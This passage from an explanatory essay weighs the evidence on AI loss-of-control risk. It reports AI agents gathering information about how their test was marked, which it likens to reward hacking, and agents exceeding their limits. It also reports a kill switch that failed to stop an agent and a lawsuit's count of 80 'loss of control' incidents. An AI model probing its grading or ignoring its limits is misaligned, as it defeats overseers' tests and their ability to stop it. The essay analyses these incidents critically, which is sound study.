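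The agents also didn't appear to be seeking power. MINT Research summarises the outside investigators' finding as reconnaissance, since the agents were gathering information about how the test was marked. This resembles reward hacking, and it suggests that a system doesn't need hostile goals to ignore its limits. It is little evidence of whether a system would resist people trying to stop it. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, has cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But a switch can fail because of an ordinary fault, so the failure alone doesn't show resistance.

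The growing number of incidents can't settle the probability of a catastrophe. California's lawsuit against OpenAI counts 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an accuser's count, and the incidents were probably not equally serious. Suppose, though, that all 80 were similar and each had the same chance p of becoming a catastrophe. None did, so the highest value of p that the record leaves open, with 95% confidence, comes from

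(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.7%

or about 1 in 27. The true chance could be a million times smaller, and the count can't tell the difference. More capable agents might also have a different chance altogether. Engineers can now begin to estimate how often agents exceed their limits, but they have no data on the steps that would turn such an incident into extinction.

The two sides already agree that AI companies should not set their own limits. The Future of Life Institute, which worries about extinction, gave no company more than a C+ in its 2026 safety index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments and were "moving the goalposts". That criticism is similar to Khlaaf and Myers West's. Robinson wants the industry to bring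 in safety experts from nuclear power and aviation, arguing that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any single meltdown. Khlaaf would presumably welcome those experts but disagree with Robinson's reason for bringing them in.
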